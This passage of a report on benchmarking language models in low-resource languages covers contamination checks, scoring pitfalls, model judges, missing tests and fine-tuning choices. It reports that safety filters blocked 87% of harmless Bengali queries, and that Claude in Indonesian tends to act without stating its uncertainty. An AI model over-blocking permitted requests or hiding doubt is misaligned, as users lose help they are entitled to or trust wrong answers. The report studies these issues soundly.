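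These STAMP rates are also lower than they should be. The method flags a pair when the odds of a false alarm are below 5%, so a well-calibrated test should flag about 5% of clean pairs. For MILU, INCLUDE and Global-MMLU together, that would be about 34 of 677 pairs, but the audit reports only eight flagged pairs.

The likely reason is that the audit could not use STAMP as designed, because the datasets were already public. Uppadhyay and colleagues instead compared each original with nine paraphrases by Qwen 3.5. Rastogi and colleagues warn against comparing human-written text with a model's rephrasing of it, because language models tend to assign higher probability to text that a model wrote. This bias would make the paraphrases look more familiar and hide some contamination.

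Both methods are even weaker in low-resource languages because each depends on another model's skill in the language. If Qwen writes poor paraphrases in Wolof, for example, the comparison becomes noisy and real contamination is harder to detect. For the quiz, GPT-4.1 wrote the altered copies. In Amharic it changed so little of the AfriMGSM problems that the options were almost identical, and even a model that had memorised the originals would have struggled to pick them out. Spelling mistakes in the copies can cause the opposite error, because a model can then pick out the original without having memorised it.

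Recognition rates also depend on the dataset name used in the quiz prompt. When Uppadhyay and colleagues gave the models the same 100 English problems under the names MGSM and AfriMGSM, recognition rates changed by between 1 and 23 points, depending on the model. A low recognition rate in a low-resource language therefore does not prove that the data is uncontaminated. Only three of the 23 model releases in the audit reported any contamination test.

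### Why the methods disagree about FLORES

Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, flagged FLORES in all seven models they tested, while STAMP flagged it in 1.2% of pairs. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram's method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the items than to a shuffled one, as it should if it trained on the published file. The method assumes that a model that hasn't seen the file assigns every order the same probability.

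FLORES probably violates this assumption because neighbouring sentences often come from the same article, which let Belebele's developers build passages from them. Any competent model will assign a higher probability to a coherent passage than to a shuffled one, whether or not it has seen FLORES. The order test may therefore flag too many models on FLORES, while the audit's version of STAMP probably flags too few.

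Several of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B for contamination, so their findings can be compared. Ahuja and colleagues flagged the model, while the audit flagged it in only three of 204 languages. Tan and colleagues used its instruction-tuned version as their uncontaminated comparison for BLOOMZ and found little sign of memorisation.

*Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models score higher on FLORES because they have already seen its sentences. GPT-5.5 and human editors adapted 200 FLORES sentences to other settings, changing the names, places and events but keeping each sentence's structure. The new versions cover 27 combinations of language and country, including Yoruba set in Nigeria and Malagasy set in Madagascar. A model that relies on memorised sentences should do worse on them.

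When translating into English, most of the 32 open models scored within 2 BLEU points of their results on the originals. Two scored more than 8 points lower, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign that they may be overfitted to FLORES. The ranking hardly changed in any language, so FLORES still seems a fair way to rank most open models, at least for translation into English, although an individual suspicious score is worth checking with the same comparison.

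### When the scoring rejects a right answer

Scoring errors mostly affect tests in which a model writes its own answer, apart from format failures such as Gemma 3 4B's zero on the Kyrgyz reading test. They are worst in languages that build long words from many parts, because many common measures rely on matching words.

If the correct answer to a question about where someone lives is "in Bishkek" and a model replies "Bishkek", the reply contains one of the answer's two words, and F1 is 0.67. In Kyrgyz, the correct answer is the single word "Бишкекте", in which the ending "-те" means "in". The reply "Бишкек" shares no whole word with it, so F1 is 0.

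Comparing letters instead of words is fairer. If the scorer counts matching pairs of neighbouring letters, "Бишкек" gets 0.83. The widely used measure chrF does something similar with longer runs of letters. But "Бишкектен", which means "from Bishkek", gets 0.93 by the same count, although it is wrong. Letter matching gives credit for the right stem but doesn't measure whether a small difference changes the meaning.

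Unsettled spelling has similar effects. In Yoruba, "ọkọ" is a husband, "ọkọ̀" is a vehicle and "ọkọ́" is a hoe, but many people leave out the tone marks when they type. A scorer that requires the marks will reject answers that most readers would accept, while one that ignores them will treat all three words as the same. In the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Joy Olusanya reports that three speech recognition models made far fewer errors on Yoruba text without tone marks than on text with them. Error rates from two Yoruba tests are therefore comparable only if both treat the marks the same way.

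The way a scoring program splits text into pieces, called tokenization, can distort scores. Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so a version of BLEU that splits text at spaces would treat a whole phrase as one word. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using a version that splits text into smaller pieces learned from many languages.

Tokenization can also hold back the model itself. In the same workshop volume, Manodyna K H and Luc De Nardi trained otherwise identical models to detect polarity in text, using either a standard tokenizer or one that follows the syllables of each script. With the standard tokenizer, scores were up to 27 points lower for Nepali and almost unchanged for English. The low Nepali score would be accurate for that model, but it would be wrong to conclude that Nepali is a harder language or that more training data is the only remedy.

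### Language models as judges

Word matching can't grade an essay or a chat reply, so researchers often use another language model as a judge, as OpenAI does for IndQA. Some judges score each answer, and others pick the better of two. In the 2023 study that introduced the method, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys how well the method works in other languages.

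The survey found 650 papers on LLM judges in the main archive of language research, but only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English, where the check matters least. One team built a judge for dialogue in five languages and tested it against human ratings only in English. Another eight papers included no check, and three of those used the judge to mark answers in languages such as Nepali and Yoruba.

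The evidence that model judges agree with native speakers is therefore uneven, though results for Romanian are encouraging. Claudiu Creanga and Liviu Dinu, also in the workshop volume, compared native speakers' labels for answers about administrative documents with judgments by Gemini models. Agreement reached 96% on whether an answer stuck to the documents and 90% on whether it addressed the question. Smaller models agreed with the speakers less often.

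Model judges do worse in languages with fewer resources. According to the survey, Watts and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed less with people in Bengali and Odia than in other Indian languages. This matters for IndQA, which covers both. Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in Latin script. A judge with this bias would inflate a model's scores in the languages where the model is weakest.

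Fu and Liu (2025) made the widest measurement in this survey, checking how consistent LLM judges were across 25 languages. Average agreement was about 0.3 on kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally likely verdicts, that would mean agreeing 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. The study compared each judge's verdicts with one another, not with those of native speakers, so it can show that a judge makes some errors but not that a consistent judge is right.

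The 33 papers do not cover most low-resource languages, so they provide no evidence on how far scores in those languages can be trusted. Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba are the only sub-Saharan languages in the papers, and no indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific appears.

Training a judge model can make its scores in a low-resource language more reliable. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) tested judges in English, Spanish and Basque. In Basque, the scores of small open models had an average correlation with the reference scores of 0.57 without extra training, 0.72 after training on Basque examples, and 0.77 after training on all three languages together, where 1 would be a perfect match. Keeping the instructions and rubrics in English also helped, even when the answers were in Basque. Starting from a model already adapted to the language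 helped too. Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, reached 0.75 without any training as a judge.

These gains apply to data similar to the training examples. On a different kind of test, extra training made some of the larger models worse. Also, each reference score was the score from 1 to 5 that GPT-4o had written the answer to deserve, not a rating by a Basque speaker. A language model then translated the answers into Basque, and professional translators corrected the translations. The study shows that a trained judge can apply a rubric to Basque text, but not that it would detect clumsy Basque.

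The most useful safeguard is to have native speakers mark some of the same answers as the judge. If they mark 100 and agree with it on 80, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is enough to tell a usable judge from one that agrees only 60% of the time. The survey also recommends running a simple measure such as chrF alongside the judge to catch answers in the wrong variety of a language. Using a judge from a different developer than the model being tested also helps, because models tend to overrate their own writing. Ten of the 33 papers relied on GPT models alone.

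## Which abilities are hardly ever tested in low-resource languages?

In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests in only one to three of the 15 task categories, compared with a median of 14 for the ten class 5 languages. The range of one to three probably describes classes 0 and 1 better than class 2, whose 17 languages average about 20 datasets each.

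Coding, safety and instruction following each make up about 1% of the 178 dataset-language pairs in class 0, or about two pairs each across 67 languages. Translation makes up 29% and classification 25%. In class 5, mathematics and reasoning make up 11% of the pairs, search and related tasks 9%, and safety 7%.

### Why the easy tasks came first

Translation and classification tests are easy to make because most of the material already exists. FLORES tests translation in every language it covers, and SIB-200 turns the same sentences into a classification test by copying topic labels across from English, without any new writing in Wolof or Samoan. A program can score both kinds of test because each topic item has one right answer and each sentence has a human translation to compare with.

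Other abilities, such as writing and following instructions, are harder to test. A letter of complaint can be good in many ways, so a fluent reader or a language model has to mark each attempt. Some instructions don't work in every language. For example, an instruction to answer in capital letters makes no sense in a script that has none.

### Open-ended writing

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, compared 16 multilingual benchmarks and found eight in which the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. The eight include IrokoBench, presumably because its mathematics problems ask for a number, so even eight is a generous count.

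Tests of longer writing are rarer. Of the audit's 51 benchmarks, only the Aya Evaluation Suite is listed purely as a test of text generation, though SEA-HELM and IndicNLG include some generation tasks. IndQA grades open-ended answers against rubrics, but only in languages used in India. The gap matters because models often read a language better than they write it, as they did with Kamtapuri.

### Following instructions

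Instruction following is easier to test than writing in general because a program can check whether a reply has exactly five sentences or contains a required word. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks in 14 South Asian languages, with about 800 prompts in each.

The team took some of the prompts from IFEval, an English test, and adapted them before translation, for example by changing the president of the USA to the prime minister of India. Other instructions translated badly. For example, "Start your reply with this word" can be impossible to obey in a language with a different word order. For six such kinds of instruction, the team searched existing Indian text for passages that already followed the instruction, and Gemini 2.5 wrote a prompt to go with each passage. Native speakers checked both sets of prompts and discarded the faulty ones.

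The table gives the percentage of 321 translated prompts on which a model followed every instruction.

| Model | English | Hindi | Odia | Sanskrit | Average of the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 88.2 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 81.6 | 53.6 | 28.0 | 32.4 | 38.2 |

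The two commercial models lost five or six points on average outside English, while Llama lost 43. Models were good at keeping to a format and avoiding forbidden words, but often failed to include a required word. They also had trouble when a prompt in Hindi asked for a reply in English. The program checks only whether a reply follows the instructions, so clumsy Odia would pass if it had the five sentences requested.

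Other tests of this kind cover more languages. Marco-Bench-MIF covers 30, and in its experiments machine-translated prompts understated accuracy by 7% to 22% compared with properly adapted ones. A low score on a roughly translated test may therefore be partly due to the translation.

### Mathematics

School mathematics is better covered than most abilities, and AfriMGSM alone has 17 African languages. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) translates 500 problems, from school to olympiad level, into 18 languages. Twelve of the languages are in classes 3 and 4, and the other six are Amharic, Odia, Tatar, Chuvash, Upper Sorbian and Lower Sorbian.

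Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science corrected machine translations of the problems. They revised fewer than ten of the Odia problems but 496 of the 500 in Chuvash. The languages include Upper Sorbian, with about 13,000 speakers, and Lower Sorbian, with about 7,000, so even a very small language can have a demanding test if a few qualified speakers are willing to check it.

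The team weighted the four levels of difficulty, with 125 problems each, so that harder ones count for more:

score = (*a*₁ + 2*a*₂ + 4*a*₃ + 8*a*₄) / 15

Here *a*₁ is the accuracy on the easiest level and *a*₄ is the accuracy on the hardest. A model that solved every problem on the easiest level and no others would score 6.7%.

GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7% in the 18 languages and 16.2% in four high-resource ones. Across all 27 models, the average gap was about two percentage points, rising to nearly five in Chuvash and Amharic. These scores are a poor measure of the models' ability because the team capped replies at 2,000 tokens, and many models reached the cap before giving an answer. The cap probably also shrinks the measured gap between languages, since a model that fails most problems in English can't score much lower in another language.

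### Conversation

Only one of the 16 benchmarks that Hakimov and colleagues compared involves more than one turn of conversation, and its turns are scripted. Their own test uses 14 dialogue games. In Taboo, for example, one copy of a model describes a word without using forbidden words, and another copy tries to guess it. A program enforces the rules and decides who has succeeded. Adding a language therefore requires translated prompts, rules for reading the replies and some word lists, but no answer key.

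The games exist in 30 languages: the 24 official languages of the European Union plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Only Irish and Maltese, both in class 2, are low-resource by the usual convention. GPT-5.4 scored 92 out of 100 in English, 92 in Maltese and 85 in Irish. GLM-5.2, the best open model, scored 66 in English, 45 in Maltese and 41 in Irish. Among the EU languages, all seven open models scored lowest in either Irish or Maltese.

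The scores come from a single run of about 400 games per language, and native speakers checked the translated material in only six languages, not including Irish or Maltese. Two copies of one model may also understand odd wording from each other that a human speaker wouldn't, so success in the games is weaker evidence of how well the model converses with people.

### Speech

Speech tests would be most useful for languages that people rarely write. But FLEURS, which uses recordings of people reading FLORES sentences aloud, excludes unwritten languages and doesn't test how well a system handles everyday conversation.

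Tests of whether a model can act on speech cover far fewer languages than the 102 in FLEURS. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) measures whether a model chooses the right software tool for spoken requests in Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. Systems that transcribed the speech and passed the text to a language model consistently beat models that worked directly from the sound. Transcribing first won't help speakers of languages that have no good transcription program.

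### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps by operating other software, such as searching a catalogue and then placing an order. Testing an agent requires a working copy of that software, so the test is much harder to translate than a list of questions. For example, a product's name has to match in the customer's request, the catalogue, the software's replies and the answer key, or an agent that does everything right can still fail.

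In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated 40 tasks into Chinese one piece of text at a time, and eight of the tasks had mismatched names or broken references. Reusing one translation for each name and having three models and human reviewers check the result reduced that number to one, but used more than three times as many tokens.

It also matters how much of the task is translated. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, adapted customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies into Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino and Mandarin. They changed the language of one part at a time:

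| Part in the local language | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (all in English) | 62% |
| Conversation only | 61% |
| Descriptions of the software tools only | 55% |
| Everything, including company policies and databases | 51% |

The third row averages two models and the others average three, so it isn't strictly comparable. Even so, a test that translated only the conversation would have missed almost all of the loss. When everything was translated, Thai had the lowest success rate, 45%. The team left out Malay and Lao because it had too few native speakers to review them.

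BabelArena has 699 tasks in 23 languages, eight of which its developers class as low-resource: Belarusian, Punjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Burmese, Lao, Tamil and Telugu. Kazakh is in class 3 on the 2020 scale, so this definition of low-resource is broader than usual. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51% of tasks in the high-resource languages and 45% in the low-resource ones. The other four models' completion rates were between 6 and 10 points lower in the low-resource languages. Translation quality may explain some of the gap, since people rated the translations only in the high-resource languages and a model rated the rest.

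Agents were also more likely to misuse a tool or repeat the same steps without progress in Tamil and Thai than in English. Some failures in Tamil happened because the agent gave a tool input in the wrong language.

BabelArena includes no languages from sub-Saharan Africa or the Pacific, and no indigenous languages of the Americas. MASSIVE-Agents covers 52 languages, but each item is a single request that the model must turn into the right command.

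### Safety

Developers train safeguards mainly on English data, so the safeguards can be weaker in other languages, and few tests can measure the difference. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks. Of the 27 that test safety, only seven focus on low-resource languages. The languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the indigenous languages of the Americas, are largely missing. Of the 37 benchmarks, 34 use only text. One exception, MuTox, tests whether programs can detect spoken abuse in 30 languages.

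Some safety benchmarks in these languages are classification tests. AfriHate, for example, has about 75,000 items in 15 African languages and tests whether a program can recognise hate speech. That is useful for moderating a website, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot would refuse a dangerous request in those languages.

Almost none of the dataset-language pairs that test safety are in class 0. Uppadhyay and colleagues put the total across all classes at roughly 25, but their own percentages imply more. Safety accounts for 7% of the 360 pairs in class 5, which is already about 25, and for 9% of the pairs in class 4, which has more pairs than class 5. The true total is probably over 60, out of about 2,400 pairs.

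Safeguards can also fail by blocking harmless messages. According to Mustafa and Wu, only five of the 27 safety benchmarks measure this systematically. In one of the five, filters that block text a model scores as statistically unusual stopped 87% of harmless queries in Bengali.

Translating English safety tests fills only part of the gap, because some harms are local. IndoSafety, a test for Indonesia, includes seven categories of harm that are missing from widely used Western lists. One is misrepresentation of Pancasila, the national philosophy.

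### What a good translation score implies

Many languages have only a translation test, so it would help if its scores predicted scores on other benchmarks. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models and nine other benchmarks, checking whether each model scored higher on those benchmarks in the languages it translated into better. The table below gives typical correlations for one of the models, Phi-4. The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores between languages that translation quality accounts for.

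| Benchmark | Median correlation | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 0.87 | 76% |
| Belebele (reading) | 0.83 | 69% |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 0.72 | 52% |
| INCLUDE (local exams) | 0.62 | 38% |

The top two figures may be somewhat inflated. Belebele's passages come from FLORES, one of the three sets of sentences used to measure translation. The HellaSwag versions were machine-translated, so the test is probably worse in languages that machines translate badly. That would lower scores in those languages regardless of what the model knows.

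Accuracy in mathematics is less closely linked to translation quality in PluraMath. Hämmerl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between the two, so translation quality accounts for only about 20% of the differences in accuracy. The correlation with putting the answer in the required format was lower, at 0.35.

None of the nine benchmarks tests long writing, conversation, tool use or safety, so the study provides no evidence that translation scores predict performance in these areas. A model could translate a language well and still have weak safeguards in it, because models learn most of their languages early in training, from large amounts of text, while safeguards are added later, using mostly English data.

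Issaka and colleagues recommend using translation as a first screening step, then testing the specific task of interest. A low translation score is more useful than a high one, because a model that can't translate a simple sentence into Ewe is unlikely to hold a conversation in it, but a model that can may still fail at conversation.

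## What does the lack of tests mean for people who fine-tune or deploy models?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, in this case to improve it in one language. Developers have to choose a model to start from, decide what data to mix in and judge when to stop. They then have to find out which abilities the model has lost and whether it performs better than a general model. Developers working in English check each step against benchmarks. Those working in a low-resource language may have only one translation test, so they make some of these decisions without test results and may not discover a mistake until they have paid for the training.

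### Choosing a base model

A developer choosing a base model needs each candidate's score in the target language and would naturally look in the model's documentation. Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Eight releases (35%) reported no multilingual dataset. The others had few datasets in common, which makes their scores hard to compare. INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM were the most common, but each appeared in only four reports. AfroBench, IrokoBench and MILU hardly appeared.

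The audit also gave each release a point for each of five disclosures: the languages in the training data, a multilingual test, the languages tested, a method for detecting contamination, and the result of that check. The 15 open models averaged 2.47 out of 5 and the eight closed ones 0.75. Nine open releases and no closed ones listed their training languages. Eleven open releases and one closed release listed the languages tested. The greater disclosure by open releases helps people who fine-tune, since they mostly need models they can download.

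A developer can claim that a model covers a language but publish little evidence for it. Sarvam, an Indian model, was trained on 22 Indian languages, but its published results seem to come mainly from one new dataset scored by a language model. Kimi K2.5's developers at least warn clearly that it is "very English centric". The audit may have missed results published elsewhere. For example, it lists OpenAI's GPT among the releases with little multilingual evidence, although OpenAI keeps a public file of MMMLU scores.

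The newest commercial models are only a little better documented. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, gives scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and smaller Claude models in 14 languages besides English. Only two of these, Swahili and Yoruba, are low-resource by the usual convention. The scores come from Global-MMLU, which covers 27 more languages that the page omits. Anthropic advises developers to run their own tests in any language they need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's training data as "diverse datasets" and names no languages in that passage.

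A team can run the comparison itself if a test exists. *ReMova* (2026), a project on English-to-Belarusian translation, compared several models before training any of them:

| Model | BLEU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (dedicated translation system) | 27.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.9 |
| MADLAD-400 (dedicated translation system) | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 10.4 |
| Aya and Qwen 2.5 | 3.6 to 4.6 |

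The paper calls Aya and Qwen 2.5 "essentially non-functional" in Belarusian, though a developer could easily have picked either because both are multilingual. The team then fine-tuned only NLLB-200 and two newer Gemma models. Without parallel text to test them on, it would have had no easy way to rule out the others.

A model that ranks first in one language may not rank first in another from the same region. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared models on Hausa, spoken in Nigeria and Niger, and Fongbe, spoken in Benin, and no model came top in both. The ranking also changed with the size of the test. On 1,000 Hausa sentences, Gemini appeared to lead with a BLEU score of 14.5, but on 10,000 it scored 11.5 and trailed. The paper recommends testing on at least 2,500 sentences, while FLORES has about 1,000 per language. Sample size may not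 explain the whole change, because Claude scored only 2.8 on the smaller set, which looks more like a failed run than an unlucky sample.

### Mixing the training data

Few low-resource languages have enough text to train on, so teams add text in other languages. This can help or harm the model, and a team has to test every language in the mixture to find out which.

*MGhana-ST* (2026) compared training a separate speech translation system for each of four Ghanaian varieties (Ga, Twi, Ewe and Fante) with training one system on all four. It ran each set-up three times from different random starting points. Joint training made almost no difference to Ga (a gain of 0.5 BLEU) or Twi (0.1), but Ewe fell from 15.5 to 8.5 and Fante from 47.6 to 42.5. The paper notes that Ewe is the only one of the four from its branch of the language family and that its recordings came from a different source. Fante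 had the least training speech, 1.6 hours compared with 6.2 for Twi.

A team with a test only for Twi would have concluded that sharing was harmless. A team that trained each system only once might have drawn almost any conclusion about Twi, because scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 BLEU points.

Yu and colleagues used far more data and added 30 African languages to their training mix without harming performance on the original 20. The two studies differ in scale, task and method, so neither is a reliable guide to what will happen in another project.

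English is the most common addition. Its effect is hard to measure even in Hindi, which is among the best-tested languages in the audit. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) describe LilMoo, a Hindi model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch instead of fine-tuning, but faced the same decisions. They trained one version on about 376 billion tokens of only Hindi text and the other on about 356 billion tokens, roughly half of them English.

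To compare the Hindi-only model with the mixed one, the team averaged their scores on six tests, corrected for guessing so that 0 is chance level and 100 is a perfect score. The Hindi-only model scored 8.7 and the mixed model 9.9. Almost all of the gain came from ARC, a school science test, where accuracy rose from 25% to 29%. The MMLU score rose by one point, and scores on the other four tests were the same to the nearest point.

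Fatimah and colleagues also report that the Hindi-only model did clearly better on Global PIQA, and suggest that English text may have weakened the mixed model's grasp of Indian culture. But both models score 58% on that test in the paper's table of final results, and the test has too few questions to reliably detect a difference of a few points.

Besides adding English, the mixed version left out the lower-quality half of the Hindi text and followed a different training schedule. Any of these changes could have produced the gain, so the results don't show that adding English helped.

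### Deciding when to stop

Longer training costs more money, and a model can start to memorise a small collection of text instead of learning the language. Developers therefore save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and test each one. A test is useful for this only if its scores rise fairly steadily as the model improves.

Fatimah and colleagues checked whether ten Hindi tests had this property. They tested the Hindi-only model about every 10 billion tokens of training and measured how much each score jumped between checkpoints, how large the score was relative to its variation, and how closely it followed the amount of training. They dropped four tests as too noisy: TruthfulQA, a test of cause and effect, a translated inference test, and a film-review sentiment test. Scores on the film reviews tended to fall as training went on. A developer using only that test might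 have stopped training while the model was still improving on most of the others.

MMLU and MILU caused a different problem. After 376 billion tokens, both scores were still less than five points above chance. CSQA, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence, passed that mark at the first checkpoint and finished at 42%. The team thinks this is because MMLU and MILU show the model a list of labelled options, a format that small models learn late. CSQA doesn't show the options, and the tester compares the probability the model assigns to each one. This matters in many low-resource languages, where an MMLU-style exam may be the only test of knowledge. A team training a small model could see no progress for weeks and abandon a model that was learning.

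The team kept MMLU despite describing its scores as erratic, so its choice of tests was partly a matter of judgement. On ARC, the Hindi-only model reached 30% less than halfway through training, but its final published score is 25%. Either the model got worse or the team scored the two results differently. The five-point difference is larger than the ARC gain the team reports for the mixed version.

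A team with no labelled test can hold back some text from training and measure how well the model predicts it, usually with perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. A project in the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* did this for nine languages of north-eastern India. Its model, NE-BERT, had a perplexity about 16 times lower on average than IndicBERT-V2, an existing model for Indian languages. The project tested a practical skill, labelling parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, in only three of the nine languages. Perplexity is a reasonable guide to when to stop training, but it doesn't show whether a model can answer a question or follow an instruction.

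### Checking what the model forgot

A model uses the same parameters for every language and skill, so training it on one language can make it worse at others. To detect this, a team has to run the same tests before and after training, including tests in languages that weren't in the training data. Yu and colleagues noticed a slight drop in performance in Ewe, Wolof and three other languages outside their training data only because they had tests in those languages.

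Some developers try to prevent the damage. According to Fatimah and colleagues, the developers of Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi trained an existing model on 200 billion tokens of Hindi and the same amount of English, probably in part to protect its English. Another Hindi project, Nanda, used a method that adds new layers to the model, which should leave more of the original intact. Finding out whether either approach protected the smaller languages that the original models knew would require tests in those languages.

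Losses in safety are the hardest to detect after fine-tuning. Only four of the 23 releases in the audit reported safety results in languages other than English: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A team that fine-tunes almost any other model has no published baseline, so it would have to measure how often the original model refused dangerous requests in, say, Hausa before it could tell whether fine-tuning had changed that.

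### Comparing the result with a general model

A fine-tuned model will usually beat the model it came from in the target language, so it is more useful to compare it with the best general model that users could choose instead. Which of these two scores higher can depend on the test.

LilMoo is a good example. The table compares its mixed version with two general models from Alibaba, using the LilMoo team's published accuracies, corrected for guessing as before. It separates MMLU and MILU, a similar exam, from the other four tests.

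| Model | Two MMLU-style exams | Other four tests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| LilMoo, 0.6 billion parameters | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 15 | 4 | 8 |

LilMoo scores lowest of the three models on the two exams, MMLU and MILU, but easily highest on the other four tests, and it has the highest average across all six. Fatimah and colleagues write that LilMoo beat both small Qwen models on five of the six tests, but in their table the smaller Qwen3 is ahead on both exams. A team building a tutor for Indian school exams should probably prefer Qwen3, since MILU is the closest of the six tests to that job. All three models are very weak, though, as even the best averages are much closer to guessing than to a perfect score.

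Training LilMoo took about a hundredth of the computing power used to train the smaller Qwen3 model. Fatimah and colleagues suggest that the computing power used for that Qwen3 model could train about 100 single-language models, if the text existed. Each language would also need tests good enough to show whether its model worked.

The general model also needs a good prompt. Prathamesh Devadiga and Paras Chopra, in the same workshop volume, got models to write Tulu without fine-tuning. Their prompt included grammar notes, lists of words from related languages to avoid, and a single way of spelling Tulu in Latin letters. In tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, the share of words from the wrong language fell from 80% to 5%, and 85% of the output was grammatical. The lists of words to avoid helped every model by 12 to 18 points, and the grammar notes added 8 to 22 points, depending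 on the model.

A team that fine-tuned a model for Tulu and compared it with the same general models under a plain prompt would have greatly overestimated what the training achieved. Devadiga and Chopra could measure the difference because they wrote their own test set and native speakers checked the results.

If several tests exist, a team also has to decide which to trust. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) compared benchmark scores with people's ratings of how well models answered open-ended questions. Of its seven tasks, the one based on Estonian state exams matched the ratings best. The paper also found that fine-tuning for Estonian improved open models on every Estonian skill it tested, but the leading commercial models still did better. A team that compared its fine-tuned model only with the original would have seen the improvement but not that users had a better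 option. The match with people's ratings was measured on models available in March 2025, and exams may not predict ratings as well in another language.

### Releasing the model

Before release, a team needs to know how well its system works for the people who will use it. Published field evidence from health, farming or public services in low-resource languages is very hard to find, so it is unclear how often deployed systems fail in ways that benchmarks miss. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests that imitate real use, which have found several such failures.

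In the workshop volume, Aramide Adebesin and Zainab Tairu wrote 460 questions and answers in Yoruba about the labels of 92 medicines sold in Nigeria. They used the questions to compare ways of finding the part of a label that a model needs to give an answer. Searching by both wording and meaning generally gave the most reliable and clinically accurate answers, while adding a step to re-rank the search results helped only sometimes. A general exam in Yoruba would not have shown which method worked best, and a team without these questions would probably have copied whatever worked in English.

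People also don't write the way test questions are written. Tanushree Yadav, in the same volume, found that the quality of nine models' instructions fell by about 11% when users wrote in Hinglish instead of English. In another paper there, Manikandan Ravikiran and colleagues found that every tokenizer they tried split nearly all of the informal Hindi expressions they tested when these were in Latin letters.

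Automatic scores can also make a system look better than its users find it. Mamadou Keita and colleagues built tools to correct grammar in Zarma, which has over five million speakers in West Africa. The best tool detected 96% of errors and, by the automatic measure, suggested the right correction 79% of the time, but native speakers rated its corrections 3.0 out of 5 on average.

A model's manner can vary between languages even if its accuracy doesn't. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter article on a study Anthropic published in July, reports that Claude is warm and reassuring in Hindi, brief and deferential in Arabic, and more likely to challenge the user's assumptions in Russian and English. In Indonesian, it tends to carry out a request without mentioning its uncertainty. This could matter a great deal in a health service, because a user who gets a wrong answer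 without a warning has less reason to check it. Accuracy tests such as IndoMMLU don't measure whether a model admits doubt.

### Will better general models make local tests unnecessary?

A team could avoid most of these decisions by using a leading commercial model and waiting for the next one to improve. There is good evidence for this view. Anthropic's page reports each model's score on a translated MMLU as a percentage of the same model's English score, and successive versions of the page show how the figures have changed:

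| Version of the page | Yoruba, best model | Yoruba, weakest model | Swahili, best model | Swahili, weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 78.9% | 46.1% | 89.5% | 64.7% |
| June 2026 | 80.3% | 52.7% | 91.1% | 78.3% |
| Late 2026 | 98.5% | 87.0% | 99.2% | 94.0% |

On these figures, the gap between Yoruba and English has nearly closed for Claude Fable 5.2. The best Yoruba figure rose by only 1.4 points between October and June, then by 18 points. By the time of the second rise, Anthropic had switched from OpenAI's MMMLU to Global-MMLU and was running the models at their maximum reasoning effort. Part of that rise may come from the change in the test, so although the models have probably improved a lot, the figures don't show by how much. Both tests are translated from English, so neither covers local knowledge.

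Translation scores suggest real but uneven progress. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, published these results in August for its harder translation items, on a scale where higher is better:

| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Tigrinya | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
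| Kyrgyz | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
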